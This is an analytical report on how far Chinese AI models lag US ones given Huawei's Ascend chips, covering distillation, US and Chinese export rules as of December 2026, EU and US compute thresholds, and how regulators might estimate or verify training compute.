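Most of the Chinese models in these comparisons probably weren't pre-trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia hardware, and Cunningham writes that Moonshot also still seems to save its Nvidia chips for its most important runs. The best test case is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. It scores near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on independent benchmarks, well below the frontier. But its pre-training took less than half the compute estimated for K3, and Meituan, a delivery company, has less experience building leading models, so the chips may explain only part of the difference.

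The observed lag is shorter than the gap in compute alone would suggest. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that leading laboratories were increasing training compute about fivefold each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh to a ninth as much compute would be 14 to 16 months behind, and one limited to Huawei's output would be about two years behind.

Better algorithms are one possible explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, about a sixteenth of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. It scored 145 on the index described above, compared with 150 for GPT-5. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also describes efficiency as a reason Chinese laboratories have gained ground.

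Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves a Chinese laboratory some of the experiments it lacks the compute to run, because a US company has already run them. US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder considers K3's uneven results consistent with that. The observed lag combines what Chinese laboratories could do with their own chips, people and data with what they get from the US, including distilled answers and smuggled chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the two.

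Distillation and foreign chips make the hardware handicap look smaller than it is, but other differences, such as Chinese companies' smaller budgets, make it look larger. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, a Chinese company would still buy fewer of them than its US rivals. According to Freedom Frequency, high salaries and plentiful compute draw many Chinese researchers to US laboratories, so a shortage of chips can also cause a shortage of talent.

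Parrack notes that failed runs, safety pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, which would have shortened China's lag without any improvement in China.

Developers' own statements come closer to isolating the effect of compute. Chi and Xu report that when the Chinese start-up MiniMax presented its M4 model on December 6, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored it 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He also had a stronger version to promote, and he didn't estimate how much sooner M4 would have been ready, or how much better it would have been, with more chips.

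*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with Moonshot, that the company normally leaves six months between major releases but would expect to need 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. This is the most direct estimate of how much scarce hardware would slow a leading Chinese laboratory, but it comes from anonymous sources and describes a hypothetical. It also concerns the amount of compute, not failures on Chinese chips.

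The causes of delays are hard to separate. According to the same article, Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on US companies' better defences against distillation, and said new US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

### Will the gap widen or narrow?

The case for a narrower gap rests mainly on software. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind but describes how better software could narrow the gap. Nvidia improved its software partly because demanding customers kept finding weaknesses in it. Chinese laboratories can't get enough Nvidia chips, so they now have good reason to find the weaknesses in Huawei's software, and they are more willing to publish technical details. Huawei could fix the problems they find and learn early what future models will need from its chips.

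Larger superpods could also help. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later, while Nvidia's fastest links currently join 72 GPUs. Larger systems suit mixture-of-experts models, which can spread their experts over many chips. But Nvidia's 72 GPUs can all communicate at full speed at once, while distant chips in Huawei's larger systems share links that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to estimate how severe that congestion would be.

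Gains from better software and reliability are limited, because neither MFU nor goodput can exceed 100%. If Huawei's customers raised MFU from 30% to 50% and goodput from 61% to 95%, they would get 2.6 times as much training from the same chips. That is a bigger improvement than Huawei expects from a new chip generation, and it would also apply to chips already installed. This one-time gain would roughly cancel the increase in Nvidia's per-chip lead that Epoch AI expects by 2027.

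The gap could widen because Nvidia keeps making faster chips and more of them. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei produces computing power equal to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times as much as in 2026. That would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. But Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's output will roughly double every year from 2026 to 2028. If it doubled twice more by 2030, Huawei would produce 3–4.5% as much as Nvidia, about the same as now.

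Before then the gap in new chips will probably widen, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out before Chinese factories can replace it. Preventing that would take a large increase in smuggling or a switch to slower memory.

US growth could slow for other reasons. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result, because the laboratory has to wait for data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Investors might also want to see returns before paying for the next increase, though they don't seem to have held back much so far. Brookings puts planned spending by the four largest US cloud and internet companies at $650 billion in a single year.

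A wider gap in compute need not mean a longer lag in capability. Chinese laboratories could keep finding more efficient ways to train, although US laboratories can also use published methods, and with more compute. Models released in 2027 should be better evidence of the hardware's effect than earlier ones, because Chinese developers will have had less access to rented Nvidia chips and to the outputs of US models. If the lag stays near seven months under those conditions, the hardware matters less than the compute gap implies. If it grows towards the 14 to 16 months predicted from compute alone, access to those chips and outputs was hiding much of the slowdown.

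## What the evidence means for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips used to train it or the amount of compute used in training. Governments can count both, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Export controls limit who can buy these chips. Compute thresholds place legal duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of FLOPs. Verification schemes try to check where chips are and what they are being used for.

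### US export rules in December 2026

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both peak at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The B200 has a TPP of 36,000.

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed the rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't. The exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as many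 of the chips to China as to US customers, and that US orders won't suffer. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Officials normally refuse applications to export faster chips to China or to supply Chinese companies outside China.

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, that limits this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that are networked to work as one count as a single data centre. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,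 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered customers.

Twelve million TPP is the equivalent of only about 760 H200s. At Llama 3's MFU and goodput, that many chips would need more than a year to do 10²⁵ FLOPs. The limit therefore covers any rented cluster large enough for frontier pre-training. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller numbers of chips in many unconnected data centres, but these would be more useful for running models than for pre-training them.

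Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both houses agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that lawmakers were backing the package on December 9, but it was not yet law.

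### China's own limits

Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips. It licenses H200 imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies must keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Each company's allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

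The chips in Hong Kong have a combined peak speed about two-thirds that of the chips Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026. Even 10,000 H200s could repeat LongCat-2.0's pre-training in about two months if they matched Beam's MFU of 21% and had a goodput of 90%.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that it was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She gave no reason.

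### Do the controls hold China back or help Huawei?

Blablová and Rahman argued in 2025 that US controls make frontier training in China much more expensive without preventing it, and that the disadvantage would last at least until the end of the decade. Epoch AI similarly expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Part of the cost is in manufacturing. Fewer than half of the chips that SMIC made on its 7-nanometre process reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Buyers also pay more for computing. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The Huawei chip has only about a fifth of the B300's peak 16-bit speed, so each unit of speed costs 2.3 times as much. Training also takes longer, and a run the size of Kimi K3's might take seven weeks on 50,000 of Huawei's chips and less than three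 on the same number of Nvidia's.

Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computation. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, a 910C and an H100 are both rated at 700 watts, but the H100 is about 30% faster. A B300 does almost twice as much arithmetic per watt as a 910C. The extra electricity use probably matters less to China than the shortage of chips, because China has been adding generating capacity much faster than the US.

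Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the best-known case against the controls. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had a commercial interest, but some Chinese observers also think the controls have helped China's chip industry. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Chen that restrictions had raised costs but also encouraged Chinese firms to coordinate investment and fix weaknesses. Companies that can't get Nvidia chips buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei can use their money and bug reports to improve its products.

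The evidence fits this argument best for software. Meituan turned to domestic chips nine months after the first US controls. With unlimited Nvidia chips, it would have had much less reason to spend three years getting the domestic ones to work. But the controls aren't the only cause of this progress. Blablová and Rahman note that the Chinese government had already identified AI hardware as a weakness in 2017 and has invested heavily in it since.

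The argument is much weaker for chip production. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced manufacturing capacity limit Huawei's output, so more demand can't do much to increase it. US controls on memory and chipmaking equipment help maintain both shortages. Allowing more H200 sales would therefore take little business from Huawei at present, though this could change around 2028 if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

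Beijing's import limits also weaken Huang's case. China has been restricting imports of chips that Washington was willing to let it buy, perhaps partly because it fears that the US will cut off supplies again. Looser US rules therefore wouldn't necessarily win back Nvidia's market. Chinese companies still want the chips. AsiaOne reported in November that the unofficial price of an eight-card H200 server was more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

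Export controls have probably helped Chinese software while limiting Chinese computing power. The limit on computing power looks like the larger effect this decade, even if Chinese chips become more reliable.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

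US thresholds are ten times as high. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. The federal government used 10²⁶ in a 2023 reporting requirement, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also used that threshold in export controls on model weights, which the November rule formally removed.

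The leading Chinese models fall on both sides of the EU's compute threshold but well below the US one. Pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 1.0 × 10²⁵ for LongCat-2.0 and perhaps 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3.

### Estimating a model's compute from outside

A regulator can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, MFU and goodput. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe a version of this method that uses a single figure for average utilization. They also allow estimates based on model size and the amount of training data, and specify that estimates should be accurate to within 30%.

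A developer can measure its own utilization, but an outsider usually has to guess. Suppose a regulator knows that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 for 35 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 376 TFLOP/s. At full speed, the cluster would have done

$$50{,}000 \times 376 \times 10^{12} \times 35 \times 86{,}400 = 5.7 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOPs}$$

The table multiplies this by different values of MFU and goodput. The results are in units of 10²⁵ FLOPs, so anything above 1 is over the EU threshold.

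| MFU | Goodput 40% | Goodput 60% | Goodput 75% | Goodput 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| 40% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.71 | 2.05 |

The estimate runs from 0.43 to 1.45 × 10²⁵, using the MFUs that developers have reported for large mixture-of-experts models on Ascend chips (19–34%) and Cunningham's range for goodput (40–75%). Even if the regulator knew the correct number of chips and days, it couldn't tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

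The chip count may also be wrong. If the 50,000 were complete 910Cs rather than single dies, every figure in the table would double, and the full range would be 0.43 to 2.9 × 10²⁵. Multiplying an MFU based on the 8-bit peak by the 16-bit peak would roughly halve the estimate.

The estimate of 1.0 × 10²⁵ avoids these problems because it is based on the model's active parameters and token count, not on the cluster. Anyone can check the parameters in the weights Meituan published, but the token count rests on Meituan's own report. The two methods agree if MFU times goodput was about 18%, which is plausible for Ascend chips. Comparing them would therefore reveal a token count that was far off, but not one that was wrong by half.

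How close LongCat-2.0's pre-training came to the AI Act's threshold matters less than it seems, because the Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If post-training took about as much computation as pre-training, as people at Meituan have said, the total was around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, clearly above the threshold. V4-Pro's pre-training fell only 3% short of the threshold, so a modest amount of post-training would have put that model above it too.

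### Location checks and cloud records

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, is meant to stop smuggling by tracking exported chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department could choose between several mechanisms, including inspections and location checks.

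In one kind of location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a key that only it holds. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways.

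The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which may give a company time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

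Neither method would have detected LongCat-2.0. Huawei sells its chips to Chinese companies inside China, so Washington has no US export to put conditions on, and Huawei has no reason to build in a US tracking system. Rules for cloud providers would also miss this kind of training. The January rule requires buyers of H200s to screen their remote users, and exporters must report users in China and several other countries to the US government. A company that trains on its own Ascend cluster doesn't appear in any of those records.

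The gap may extend beyond China, because Huawei now sells access to its Ascend 950s abroad. Blablová and Rahman write that US rules effectively blacklist Chinese AI chips everywhere, so anyone who uses them risks sanctions. That risk may discourage customers, but it doesn't reveal what the remaining customers are training.

Huawei's output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's by peak speed, so checks on Nvidia chips alone would cover far more computing power than they missed. But if developers used all of Huawei's 2026 chips for training, at an MFU of 30% and a goodput of 61%, they could repeat LongCat-2.0's pre-training about 500 times in a year. Most of the chips will run models instead, but a small fraction would be enough for several large training runs.

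### What outsiders can still see

A large cluster is hard to hide completely. The chips in Meituan's cluster would draw about 20 megawatts if they were 910Bs and 35 megawatts if they were complete 910Cs, before counting cooling, networking and host processors. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections. Slower and less efficient chips make a given run easier to notice, because it needs more machines and electricity or takes longer. But many ordinary data centres use tens of megawatts, and a photograph can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering users' questions.

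Chip production is a better guide to the largest runs, since only a few Chinese factories make the processors and memory. At the same MFU and goodput, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOPs in 90 days would take about 128,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 40% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Analysts would have a fair chance of noticing if one developer received that many, but little chance of noticing a run the size of LongCat-2.0 from production figures.

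A developer could also hide training by overstating how unreliable its hardware is. Suppose inspectors have access to a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910Bs, and its owner reports a goodput of 50% when the true figure is 90%. At an MFU of 30%, the unreported time would provide 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in a year, seven times the compute used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. A claimed goodput of 50% would look suspicious on a mature Nvidia cluster, but inspectors could not dismiss it on Ascend chips, because no developer has published a goodput for a long run on them.

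Power meters would help, since chips waiting for a restart use less electricity than chips that are training. Inspectors would also need the cluster's failure logs and checkpoints to distinguish a secret run from work that the cluster had to repeat after a failure.

### Agreements that cover every maker's chips

The US couldn't close these gaps alone, so some researchers have proposed international agreements covering chips from any maker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which by peak speed is about 42 Ascend 910Bs or 21 complete 910Cs. LongCat-2.0's pre-training used ten times the compute the draft would allow.

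Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips have been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full account of its training runs. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of training to see whether the account was true.

Inspectors could borrow the methods Google and Meituan already use to find faulty chips, which rely on repeating calculations and comparing the results. But different makers' chips round numbers differently, so a US inspector couldn't reproduce an Ascend run exactly on Nvidia hardware. The inspector would need Ascend chips and some way to check that Huawei's software hadn't been altered to hide anything.

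China would presumably want equal access in return. The US also has chips that export-based checks would miss, such as the TPUs in Google's US data centres, so an agreement acceptable to both sides would have to cover those too.

Negotiators would also have to agree on how to compare chips. Peak speed is a reasonable basis as far as MFU is concerned, since well-tuned Ascend and Nvidia systems seem to use similar shares of it. But it doesn't account for goodput. If Chinese clusters spent 50% of their time on useful training and US clusters 90%, equal limits on peak speed would allow the US almost twice as much training. China could reasonably ask for a higher limit, but if its clusters then became more reliable, it could train more without adding any chips for inspectors to count.
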